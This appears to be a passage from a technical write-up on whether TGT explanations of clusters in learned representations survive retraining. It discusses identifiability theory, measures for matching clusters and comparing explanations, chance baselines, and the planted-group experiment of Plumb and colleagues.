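When one group splits, the explanations for the other groups can change, because TGT fits all the groups together with a single λ. In a map with 18 groups, one split raises the number of pairs from 153 to 171. The new pairs affect the basis translations of all the other groups, so the explanation for Group 3 and Group 17 might shift because a third group split. By contrast, the mean difference between two groups doesn't depend on any other group.

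Smaller changes occur at the borders between groups. For example, a group of 100 cells might include ten that lie towards a neighbouring group. For some gene, the ten average 0.5, the other 90 average 0, and the neighbouring group averages 1, so the two groups' means differ by 0.95. If the first group looks tighter after retraining and the analyst leaves out the ten border cells, the difference becomes 1.00. Leaving out border cells raises the difference for genes that change gradually from one group to the other, but hardly affects genes that don't. A list of the 250 largest differences can therefore gain and lose genes near the cut-off, even though the groups are almost the same.

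### The search for the explanation

Most of TGT's own randomness comes from the order in which it draws pairs of groups. With a linear encoder, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. A long enough search therefore reaches the same lowest loss in any order, though several shifts may achieve it. With a neural network, the search is not guaranteed to reach the lowest loss, and two runs on the same encoder may find different shifts.

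Details of the search can also change the explanation. Ordinary gradient steps rarely bring an entry to exactly zero, which may be why small values such as 0.01 and 0.03 remain in TGT's explanations of the toy data. When TGT keeps only 250 of 13,166 genes, genes with similarly small values near the cut-off can replace one another. The choice of λ can vary too. Correctness is a share of points, so in a group of 20 points it changes in steps of 0.05, and several values of λ can score nearly the same. A single point that crosses the threshold may then change which λ is chosen, and with it the whole explanation.

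### When training determines a representation

Statisticians call a model **identifiable** if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of data. Neural networks are not identifiable, for the trivial reason that swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Researchers therefore ask whether all the best models share one representation, apart from simple changes such as rotations.

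An explanation based on a variational autoencoder's hidden coordinates can change when the model is retrained, because the data don't determine those coordinates. The model assumes that the coordinates z follow a fixed distribution, called the prior, and that a decoder turns them into data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that rotating a spherical Gaussian prior leaves it unchanged. If the decoder undoes the rotation, the model generates the same data from different coordinates. The paper proves that the problem affects every prior that doesn't depend on an additional observed variable.

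Turning each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre also preserves a spherical Gaussian. Unlike a rotation, this bends straight lines into spirals and changes the distances between groups, so it can change a sparse translation.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove that data can determine the coordinates, up to certain transformations, if the prior depends on another observed variable, such as a class label or a time index. They assume that the coordinates are independent of one another once this variable is known, that they follow distributions from the exponential family (which includes the Gaussian), and that the decoder never maps two different z to the same output before noise is added. Under these and some further conditions, unlimited data determine the coordinates up to a separate transformation of each one, followed by a linear transformation.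 In their experiment on synthetic data, such a model came close to the true joint distribution of data and coordinates, but an ordinary variational autoencoder did not. The theorem does not cover scvis, because its prior doesn't depend on any such variable. The t-SNE term in scvis's training may rule out many of the alternative coordinates, but this does not prove that the data determine them.

A second line of theory concerns models that predict a label y from an input x. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models in which the probability of y is proportional to

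exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here f(x) is the representation of the input, g(y) is a vector for the label, and the dot stands for their inner product. Many classifiers and language models have this form. For any two labels a and b,

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

If two trained models give exactly the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. With M-dimensional representations, M suitable pairs of labels give M such equations, and solving them shows that one model's f is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. The labels must be varied enough, which for a classifier means at least M + 1 classes. The probabilities must also be equal, which Roeder and colleagues expect only with unlimited data and complete training.

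The experiments suggest that real models move towards this limit. On simulated data with 18 classes, two networks with different starting weights learned nearly the same two-dimensional representation, up to a linear transformation. On small images, the similarity rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of the language model GPT-2, the last layers were more similar than the earlier ones, which fits the theorem, since it covers only the last layer.

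A linear transformation can stretch the representation, so even this result would not ensure that a sparse translation survives retraining unless λ is close to zero. Autoencoders are also outside this family of models because their decoders are not linear.

### Nearly equal outputs

In practice, two training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with nearly equal probabilities can have very different representations. It measures the gap between the models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical, and the similarity of their representations with the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

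One construction takes a model whose inputs form one cluster per label and builds a second model with the clusters in a different order. Making the label vectors longer makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations stayed at or below 0.001. A confident model gives the wrong labels almost no probability, so the arrangement of the wrong labels hardly affects the KL divergence.

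Something similar happened when they trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one model the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem because the models' outputs were far from equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. But it shows that two models can perform almost equally well and still arrange the same clusters differently.

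*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure of closeness, the distance between two models' logits, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It proves that if two models of the family studied by Roeder and colleagues have sufficiently close logits, their representations are close to linear transformations of each other. The proof assumes that the models have the same number of labels and dimensions, and that the logits vary in as many directions as the representation has dimensions.

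A small KL divergence can also guarantee close logits if at least one of the models gives every label some minimum probability τ. The guarantee is stronger if both models do. With τ below 1/3, the squared logit distance is then at most

(4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

For τ = 0.01, the factor is about 8,500. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 8.5, which may be far too loose to support any conclusion about the representation. The 2026 paper reaches the same conclusion about the bound in practice. An analyst therefore can't infer from similar losses that two training runs produced similar representations.

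### Autoencoders and the limits of the theory

The result most relevant to TGT comes from Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They distinguish **statistical identifiability**, which means that every training gives the same representation, from **structural identifiability**, which means that every training recovers the hidden factors that generated the data. Their main theorem on the first covers autoencoders. It assumes that training reaches the optimum on unlimited data, that this optimum determines the reconstructions, and that the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Two trained encoders then agree up to rotation, reflection and shift, with a remaining error proportional to

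√(2L + L²)

Rotation, reflection and shift are exactly the changes that leave the sparse-translation loss the same. But the error term grows quickly, from 0.14 when the decoder distorts distances by 1% to 0.46 when it distorts them by 10%, before multiplication by constants that don't depend on the model. A two-dimensional map of thousands of genes probably distorts distances much more than that. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on the decoder is hard to test, and don't address limited data or incomplete training.

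The prediction was tested on pairs of autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits from different seeds. The pairs agreed more closely when their decoders were made to preserve distances better. Between two separately trained image classifiers, the average mismatch after the best rotation, shift and rescaling was 0.206 of the representation's diameter. An error of that size on a crowded two-dimensional map could easily put a point in the wrong group.

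Evidence from translation models also suggests caution. In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their seeds, along with models for larger sets of languages. They split each output vector into contributions from different parts of the network, then measured the relative length and direction of each contribution. These measures sometimes varied more between seeds than between translation tasks. Rotating the whole space can't explain this, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. But the contributions could differ between two networks that produce the same output vectors, so the finding is weaker evidence about the representation as a whole.

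Even a perfect identifiability result of this kind wouldn't solve the duplicated-feature problem, because Nelson and colleagues' theorem compares encoders only on inputs that occur in the data. If x4 copied x1 exactly, encoders A and B would agree perfectly on all of those inputs, without any rotation, and would still give different sparse translations. A guarantee for TGT would also have to cover the altered points that TGT passes through the encoder.

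D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in other conditions. Encoders A and B are two such models. More cells from the same kind of retina would not distinguish them, because x1 and x4 would still rise and fall together. Cells in which a drug or mutation had raised x1 without changing x4 would distinguish them, because A would place these cells much further along the map than B would.

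## How stability is measured

Retraining produces a second representation with its own clusters and explanations. To measure stability, the analyst matches clusters across the two trainings, compares the explanations for matched clusters, and then tests each explanation in the other training's encoder. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing what scores to expect by chance and how many retrainings they come from.

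### Matching the groups

For every group *i* in training A and every group *j* in training B, the analyst counts the points n_ij that belong to both. Suppose that 100 points form three groups in A and four in B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| A2 | 27 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 38 | 23 | 12 | 100 |

The **Hungarian algorithm** finds the one-to-one pairing with the most shared points. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 83 points. Repeatedly pairing the two groups with the largest remaining overlap would give the same result in this table but can give a lower total in others. If A1 shared 30 points with B1 and 25 with B2, while A2 shared 28 with B1 and 2 with B2, this method would pair A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for 32 shared points. The Hungarian algorithm would pair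 A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for 53.

The matching should use only the groups' members. Matching groups by their average features would select pairs that differ in similar ways, so their explanations would agree more than they should.

The usual score for membership stability is the **adjusted Rand index** (ARI), which is based on pairs of points. Let S be the number of pairs that are in the same group in both trainings, S_A the number in the same group in A, S_B the number in the same group in B, and P the number of all pairs. Then

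ARI = (S − E) / ((S_A + S_B)/2 − E), where E = S_A × S_B / P

E is the value of S expected by chance for groups of these sizes. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. In the example, S is 1,277, S_A is 1,650, S_B is 1,373 and P is 4,950, so E is about 458 and the ARI is 0.78.

Large groups dominate this index because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of group size. Suppose that 1,000 points form two groups of 490 and one of 20, and that the small group merges into a large one after retraining. The ARI is still 0.96, even though every explanation involving the small group now refers to a group that no longer exists. The analyst should therefore also report the overlap of each matched pair, for example as the number of shared points divided by the number of points in at least one of the two groups. The overlaps for the pairs in the table are 0.95,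 0.90 and 0.51. An overlap of 0.5 is a natural minimum for calling two groups the same, because any partner above it must contain more than half of a group's points, and only one partner can do so.

B4 has no match. Forcing one would make the comparison meaningless, but dropping B4 without comment would hide that A3 split. One solution is to report explanation stability only for pairs in which both groups have a match, together with the share of the original pairs that remain. This share matters because losing one group removes many pairs. On a map with 18 groups, it removes 17 of the 153 pairs, and the average over the rest could rise simply because the least stable group is gone. When a group has split cleanly, the analyst can also merge the pieces and compare the result with the original group.

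If two training runs used different subsets of the data, their groupings can only be compared on the points they share. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* uses random subsets of 70% and scores only the points in both subsets. Two such subsets share about 49% of the data on average, so a group of 20 points would have about ten left to compare. An encoder avoids this loss because it can also place points it never saw in training.

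### Comparing the explanations

Once the groups are matched, the analyst has two lists of feature changes for the same difference. In the invented example below, the housing data has 13 features and each explanation uses five of them. All the features are on a common scale, because otherwise a tax rate in dollars would outweigh the rest.

| Explanation | Large lots | Tax rate | Highway access | Rooms | Crime | Pollution | Age |
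|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, e | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, f | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), practitioners told the researchers that they consider two explanations to disagree if the top *k* features differ. The paper defines feature agreement and sign agreement, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses the same measures. Both can be applied to two trainings, along with several simpler scores:

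| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared features / k | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared features / features in either list | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign / k | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Cosine | e·f / (‖e‖₂‖f‖₂) | 0.75 |
| Change in total size | (‖f‖₁ − ‖e‖₁) / ‖e‖₁ | −0.04 |
| Relative difference | ‖f − e‖₁ / ‖e‖₁ | 0.83 |

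Here ‖e‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in e, and ‖e‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Jaccard similarity and feature agreement contain the same information when both lists have *k* features, so reporting one is enough. The relative difference is close to what Plumb and colleagues plotted for their retrained explanations, which was the absolute difference from the original scaled by the original.

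One large entry can dominate the cosine. If two explanations both change the same feature by 10, and each also changes four features by 1 that the other leaves unchanged, their cosine is 0.96 but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.11. Whether they agree depends on whether the analyst cares about the small changes. The cosine also ignores overall size, because it compares only directions. When the map in the earlier example doubled in size at a fixed λ, the shift went from (0.80, 0.10) to (0.95, 0.25). The cosine between the two shifts is 0.99, but the sum of the entries grew by a third.

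If a retrained encoder relies on a near copy of the original feature, all of these overlap measures count the swap as a complete miss. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several scores that give credit for such swaps. It calculates them for all 16,384 pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features, and finds that every adjusted score differs strongly from the unadjusted one. An adjusted score suits an analyst who wants to know whether both trainings found the same pattern. It would mislead a biologist deciding which of two correlated genes to switch off, who needs to know whether one was swapped for the other.

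The comparison should also use the same points for both trainings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counts the pairs of features that change order across importance rankings from 50 models. When each model had a different split into training and test data, 37% of pairs were unstable, compared with 23% when all models shared one split and differed only in their seeds. The paper attributes the gap to the changing test data, but the training data changed too, so some of the gap may reflect real differences between the models.

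### The similarity score of Plumb and colleagues

Plumb and colleagues defined a similarity score for a different purpose. They tuned λ separately for each explanation length, so a one-feature explanation could in principle use a feature that the two-feature explanation left out. To check for this, they compared a shorter explanation e₁ with a longer one e₂:

similarity(e₁, e₂) = Σᵢ |e₁[i]| · 1[e₂[i] ≠ 0] / ‖e₁‖₁

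The indicator 1[e₂[i] ≠ 0] is 1 if e₂ changes feature *i* and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of e₁'s total change that falls on features e₂ also uses. It is 1 if the shorter explanation uses only features from the longer one, and 0 if they have no features in common. The mean difference always scores 1, because shortening it only removes features.

The score is asymmetric, which makes sense for comparing a short list with a long one. In the housing example, a one-feature explanation that changes only lot size has a similarity of 1 to the original five-feature explanation, while the similarity in the other direction is 0.39. Two training runs have no such order, so an analyst who uses the score for retraining should fix the same *k* for both and average the two directions. Averaging makes any similarity score symmetric without changing its mean over all pairs of runs, as Nogueira, Sechidis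 and Brown (2018) note in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*.

For the two housing explanations, the score is 0.74 in one direction and 0.73 in the other. Both are well above the Jaccard similarity of 0.43 because the shared features have the larger values. But the score would stay the same if every sign in the retrained explanation were reversed, which would make it describe the opposite difference. The score also doesn't depend on the sizes of the changes in e₂. If the analyst doesn't set small entries to zero, a retrained explanation with tiny values for all features would score perfectly against any other explanation. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the same features return, but it needs to be reported with sign agreement and a measure of size.

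### Trying an explanation in the other encoder

The **cross-application score** is the correctness of a shift in an encoder other than the one that produced it. If δ_A is the shift that training A gives from group X to group X′, the score in training B is

(1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} 1[∃ x′∈X′ : ‖r_B(x + δ_A) − r_B(x′)‖² ≤ ε_B]

The score is the share of points in X that land near some point of X′ on B's map after the shift. The groups come from A, so the calculation doesn't need matching groups in B, but ε_B must be calibrated on B's map. The score also depends on direction, so the analyst should apply B's explanations in A as well.

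Two reference values help interpret the score. One is the correctness of B's own explanation for the same groups, because a score of 0.7 is excellent if B's own explanation scores only 0.7. The other is the score without any shift, which is high if the groups overlap on B's map. If B's encoder does not use the only feature in which two groups differ, every point is already near the target group, and any explanation that changes only that feature scores 1.

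Research on counterfactual explanations for classifiers has applied the same idea to individual inputs. *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021) tests explanations from one model on 100 models with different starting weights and on 100 models that were each trained with one data point removed. Results vary widely across studies. In *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024), most combinations of method and dataset kept more than 90% of explanations valid, while *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) reports that simple methods for randomised ensembles, such as random forests, often kept fewer than half valid. Counterfactual explanations may stop just past a decision boundary, where a small change in the model can invalidate them. TGT is designed to reach the centre of the target group, which leaves more room for error, so these results may not apply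 to it.

Feature overlap and cross-application can disagree completely. For example, two groups from the four-variable dataset might differ by 1 in x1, in its copy x4 and in x2. For simplicity, λ is close to zero, all the points of a group land together, and landing within 0.3 of the target counts as near. The original encoder returns the coordinates 0.55x1 + 0.45x4 and x2. Its explanation raises x1 by 1.82 and x2 by 1.

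Retraining might shift the weights slightly, so that the first coordinate becomes 0.45x1 + 0.55x4. The new explanation then raises x4 by 1.82 instead of x1, and the two explanations share only x2. The original explanation still moves points 82% of the required distance along the first coordinate, which is close enough to give it a cross-application score of 1. Both explanations are valid in both encoders, and there was little reason to prefer one over the other. The analyst could reasonably report that changing either x1 or x4 works.

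The reverse happens if the retrained encoder's first coordinate is x1 alone. The new explanation then raises x1 and x2 by 1 each. Both explanations use the same features with the same signs, and their cosine is 0.96. But in the new encoder the original shift overshoots the target by 0.82, so its cross-application score is 0. Comparing only the feature lists would suggest perfect stability, because it ignores how much each feature must change.

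### Agreement by chance

Explanations can share features even if they have nothing to do with each other. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, works out how often this happens when two sets of *k* features are drawn at random from *n*. The probability that they share exactly *r* features is

P(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average number of shared features is k²/n. With 13 features and five chosen, as in the housing example, this gives:

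| Features shared | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.4% | 27.2% | 43.5% | 21.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Two random explanations share 1.9 features on average and share three or more about 25% of the time, so the three shared features in the housing example are weak evidence of stability. Searching for a match weakens the evidence further. If an analyst searched all 45 pairs among ten groups for an explanation that shares at least four features with the original, an average of 1.4 pairs would match by chance.

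Kuncheva corrects for chance by rescaling the number of shared features so that random sets average 0 and identical sets score 1:

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Correcting for chance can give different values for the same raw overlap. Two lists of five features that share two have a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, and so do two lists of 250 genes that share 100. If the five features are chosen from the 13 in the housing data, the corrected index is 0.03, which is no better than chance. If the 250 genes are chosen from the 13,166 in the retina data, it is 0.39, because two random lists of that length would share only about five genes.

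The other measures also have chance baselines. If signs are random, on average half of the features that overlap by chance disagree in sign, so sign agreement averages 0.19 for the housing data. The cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.28 for the 13 housing features and less than 0.01 for the retina genes. The similarity score of Plumb and colleagues averages k/n, or 0.38 for the housing data.

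These baselines assume that every feature is equally likely to appear, which makes them too easy to beat, because a model may favour the same few features whatever it is explaining. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) compares language models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. Each explanation gives every word in a text a relevance value, and the score is the correlation of one model's values with the average of the others'. Random explanations would score about 0. But texts whose class was defined by the absence of a name still scored around 0.7, even though they contained no word that indicated the class. The researchers suggest that some positions in the sentence tend to receive more relevance than others.

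For group differences, a stricter baseline compares each explanation with the explanations for other pairs in the retrained model. If the explanation for Groups 3 and 17 shares 150 genes with its counterpart after retraining but also shares 140 with the explanations for unrelated pairs, the agreement mostly reflects what the encoder responds to in general. This baseline can be too strict because some of those pairs may differ in the same genes, especially pairs that share a group. Retraining on data without real groups would provide another baseline.

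### How many retrainings are enough

The **reappearance rate** of an explanation is the share of retrainings in which it returns, under a fixed rule for what counts as returning. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure it in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders with different seeds and took one as the reference. For each of its features, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. If the seeds are independent, this count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. This method cannot count features that the reference run missed, so they repeated the measurement with five different reference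 runs.

Each feature was matched to its nearest counterpart, so two features could share a match. Switching to Hungarian matching, which requires one-to-one matches, barely changed the set of matched features. The choice matters more with a handful of groups, because two groups that merge would both match the same new group.

A perfect record over a few retrainings is weak evidence. If the true reappearance rate is *p*, an explanation returns in all *n* independent retrainings with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

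p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Retrainings, all successful | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the reappearance rate | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

If an explanation returns in a single retraining, its true rate of return could still be as low as 0.05, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 0.95 takes 59 retrainings without a failure. With ten retrainings, the lower bound on the rate is 0.74 if the explanation returns every time and 0.61 if it fails once.

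The bound applies to one explanation chosen in advance. If the explanations for all 153 pairs of groups on an 18-group map had a true reappearance rate of 0.74, about eight would reappear in all ten retrainings, and an analyst who picked those out afterwards would overestimate their stability. The bound also covers only what the retrainings varied. Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 models for each task, but all the models for a given language started from the same pretrained network, so a reappearance rate from them would not measure the effect of changing the pretraining.

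Analysts can also calculate reappearance rates for single features. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for analysing nucleotide sequences, fits its feature selection to 100 random halves of the data and records how often it selects each feature. It keeps features whose frequency is at least τ. If the selection picks *q* of *p* features on average, the expected number of kept features that are no more likely than chance to be selected is at most

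q² / ((2τ − 1)p)

With 250 of 13,166 genes and τ = 0.9, the limit is about six genes, which is useful for a list that could contain more than 200. With five of 13 housing features, the limit is 2.4, nearly half of the list. At τ = 0.6, the limit for the housing data rises to 9.6, more than the number of features that could reach that frequency.

Many stability scores instead average the similarity over all pairs of runs. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in nine of them. Suppose that nine runs select the same five of 13 features and the tenth selects five others. Kuncheva's index is 1 for 36 of the pairs and −0.625 for the nine pairs that include the tenth run, so the average is 0.675. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.10. Nogueira and colleagues derive a formula that treats the runs as the independent observations,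 which gives a standard error of 0.25. One unusual run caused all the disagreement, and ten runs are too few to show whether such runs make up 1% or 30% of all training runs.

Their stability measure starts from how often each feature appears, not from pairs:

1 − [average over features of M/(M − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)] / [(k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d)]

Here M is the number of runs, p̂ is the share of runs that select a given feature, k̄ is the average number of selected features, and d is the number of all features. The measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index when every run selects the same number of features, so it also gives 0.675 in the example. Unlike her index, it works when that number varies. They suggest calling values above 0.75 excellent and values below 0.40 poor, but these cutoffs come from research on agreement between human raters and have no special justification for explanations.

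Loncour and colleagues compare each run with the average of the others. This gives higher values than comparing runs in pairs, because averaging reduces noise, so scores from the two methods are not interchangeable. For example, if the runs share a common pattern and have independent noise of equal size, an average pairwise correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.7 when each of 100 runs is compared with the mean of the rest.

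### Five retrainings scored by every measure

The table extends the example with x1, x2 and x4 to five retrainings. The original encoder's first coordinate is 0.55x1 + 0.45x4, and its second is x2. "Rotated" is the original encoder with its map turned. Three others change the first-coordinate weights on x1 and x4, to 0.45 and 0.55 in "near tie", 1 and 0 in "x1 only", and 0.1 and 0.9 in "mostly x4". In "x2 lost", the encoder keeps the original first coordinate but ignores x2, so four groups of 100 points merge into two of 200. Each score compares a retrained explanation with the original, using two features per explanation. The chance column assumes two features chosen at random from four, with random signs. For the cross-application score, it assumes no shift.

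| Measure | Rotated | Near tie | x1 only | Mostly x4 | x2 lost | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | No match | 0.39 |
| Sign agreement | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | No match | 0.25 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.32 | No match | 0 |
| Change in total size | 0 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.25 | No match | – |
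| Relative difference | 0 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.04 | No match | – |
| Similarity score of Plumb and colleagues (average of both directions) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.41 | No match | 0.50 |
| Cross-application score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The original explanation works in "near tie" but not in "mostly x4", although the two have the same Jaccard similarity and "near tie" has the lower cosine similarity. The explanation also works in "x2 lost", even though the change it makes to x2 no longer has any effect and the groups it was meant to separate have partly merged.

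## The planted-group experiment and its replications

Two explanations can agree after retraining and still contain the wrong features, and real data comes with no list of the right ones to check against. Plumb and colleagues therefore added a group to the data whose difference from an existing group they had chosen themselves. They did this on three small public datasets, which describe iris flowers, housing districts in Boston and heart patients. This experiment is the main evidence for their claim that TGT's explanations survive retraining.

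### Planting a known difference

A **planted group** is a copy of a real group, altered in known features and added to the data. If D is the original dataset and G is one of its groups, the altered copy is G′ and the enlarged dataset is D′ = D ∪ G′. To make G′, Plumb and colleagues added these amounts to the features of G, along with random noise between −0.1 and 0.1:

| Dataset | Group copied | Feature | Change |
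|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 | Sepal width | −0.4 |
| Boston housing | 1 | Share of land zoned for large lots | +0.9 |
| | | Tax rate | −0.5 |
| Heart disease | 1 | Resting electrocardiogram result | −0.9 |
| | | Chest pain caused by exercise (angina) | +0.6 |

The amounts must refer to rescaled features, because the raw tax rate is in the hundreds and a change of 0.5 would be negligible.

Plumb and colleagues required that the points of a planted group, G′, lie roughly within the range of the original data and that the original encoder *r* place them in a roughly distinct group. They reasoned that if *r* put G′ on top of another group, it would represent the two as similar, and TGT could not be expected to explain a difference missing from the representation.

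The planted groups were large. Group 0 of the Iris data has 43 flowers, so its copy makes up 22% of the enlarged dataset. Group 1 of the heart data has 108 patients, and its copy makes up 26%. An autoencoder that reconstructs about a quarter of its data badly has a high training loss, so training strongly pushed the retrained encoder to represent the planted change. This pressure would be much weaker for a rare cell type.

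Plumb and colleagues then trained a second encoder, r′, on the enlarged dataset and used TGT to produce three sets of explanations:

| Set | Encoder | Encoder trained on | Data explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r | D | D |
| Modified | r | D | D′ |
| Retrained | r′ | D′ | D′ |

The Modified explanations can differ from the Original ones even though the encoder is the same, because TGT fits all the groups together. Adding a fourth group to the three in the Iris data raises the number of pairs from three to six, so half of the pairs that TGT can draw include the planted group. In the heart data, the number of pairs rises from 28 to 36.

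### What TGT recovered

On all three datasets, with both the original and the retrained encoder, TGT identified the features that Plumb and colleagues had changed and got the sizes of the changes approximately right. The housing result is unlikely to be luck, since a random choice of two of the 13 features would be right one time in 78. The Iris result is weaker evidence, because a random choice among four features would be right a quarter of the time.

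Plumb and colleagues plausibly attribute the errors in size to the penalty on feature changes. A shortfall of 0.2, as in the earlier example with λ at 0.4, would halve the change in sepal width from −0.4 to −0.2 and reduce the change in zoning from 0.9 to 0.7. It would also distort the proportions within an explanation. The true zoning change is 1.8 times the size of the tax change, but TGT would make it 2.3 times.

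An analyst could check this by keeping the selected features and refitting their sizes with λ set to zero. If the penalty is the only cause, the errors should disappear. Plumb and colleagues don't report this test, so a curved encoder may also have contributed to the errors.

They also observed that *r*′ often separated the planted group from the others better than *r* did. In the same example, if the retrained encoder responded twice as strongly to sepal width and λ stayed the same, the estimate would be −0.35 instead of −0.2, which would reduce the shortfall. A retrained explanation can therefore differ from the old one because it is more accurate.

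The second question was whether the explanations for the original groups changed. Plumb and colleagues report that adding the planted group without retraining caused no significant change, so TGT apparently did not trade accuracy on the old pairs for accuracy on the new ones. After retraining, they found the explanations "generally similar", with some added noise.

The evidence for both comes from plots of the relative difference between the new and original explanations. Plumb and colleagues report no average or significance test, and they do not say whether they calculated the difference for each feature separately or for the explanation as a whole. If one entry rises from 0.01 to 0.03 in an explanation whose entries' absolute values sum to 1, the difference is 200% of that feature's original value but only 2% of the whole explanation.

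It is also unclear how close two explanations must be to count as similar, because Plumb and colleagues report no second TGT run on the same encoder and no comparison with other pairs of groups.

### How easy the planted difference was to find

Apart from the small noise, the planted difference is a single shift in one or two features, which is exactly the kind of difference TGT looks for. G′ has nearly the same shape and spread as G, so the problem with translating between a narrow group and a wide one can't arise from the features themselves. Real groups need not differ so simply. The heart data, for example, include groups of 5 and 7 patients alongside the group of 108, and we have no reason to expect their spreads to match. Recovering a planted shift shows that TGT works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence of how often they hold.

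The mean difference would have found the planted change more accurately. Plumb and colleagues report no mean differences for this experiment, but these follow from how they built G′. Every flower in Group 0 has a copy in G′, so the mean differences for the unaltered features are exactly zero. The mean difference in sepal width is −0.4 plus the average of 43 random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1. The standard error of that average is about 0.009, so the mean difference would almost always lie between −0.42 and −0.38.

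The mean difference would also do at least as well as TGT for the original groups, since it could change only if points changed groups. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer TGT. Plumb and colleagues demonstrated a separate advantage of TGT elsewhere, which is that it can move points across the map with few features.

This comparison is a little unfair to TGT, because an exact copy removes the sampling noise that normally complicates a mean difference. Two separate samples of 43 flowers would differ slightly in all four measurements even if they came from the same population. Making the planted group from one half of G and comparing it with the other half would have tested both methods more realistically.

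### Features that the encoder already used

Because G′ must form its own group on the old map, the test only covers features that the old encoder responds to. In the earlier example with duplicated features, encoder A returns 0.7x1 + 0.3x4 and encoder B returns 0.3x1 + 0.7x4. Raising x1 by 1 moves a copied group 0.7 units on A's map, while raising x4 by 1 moves it only 0.3. If a group has to move half a unit to stand apart, an analyst with encoder A can plant this change in x1 but not in x4, and the reverse is true for encoder B. Both analysts would recover their planted change and could conclude that their encoder had picked up the right feature, without finding out that it responds weakly to another feature that carries the same information.

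A planted change can closely resemble a pattern already in the data. In the housing experiment, Plumb and colleagues planted an increase in zoning for large lots and a decrease in the tax rate. Both changes, along with two others, were already in TGT's explanation of the original Groups 0 and 2. In the heart data, the planted change involved exercise-induced angina, which was already part of the explanation for Groups 1 and 3. The Iris experiment was harder in this respect, because the planted change was in sepal width, while TGT's one-feature explanations of the original groups relied on petal width. Plumb and colleagues don't report how many candidate changes they rejected because the copy failed to form a group.

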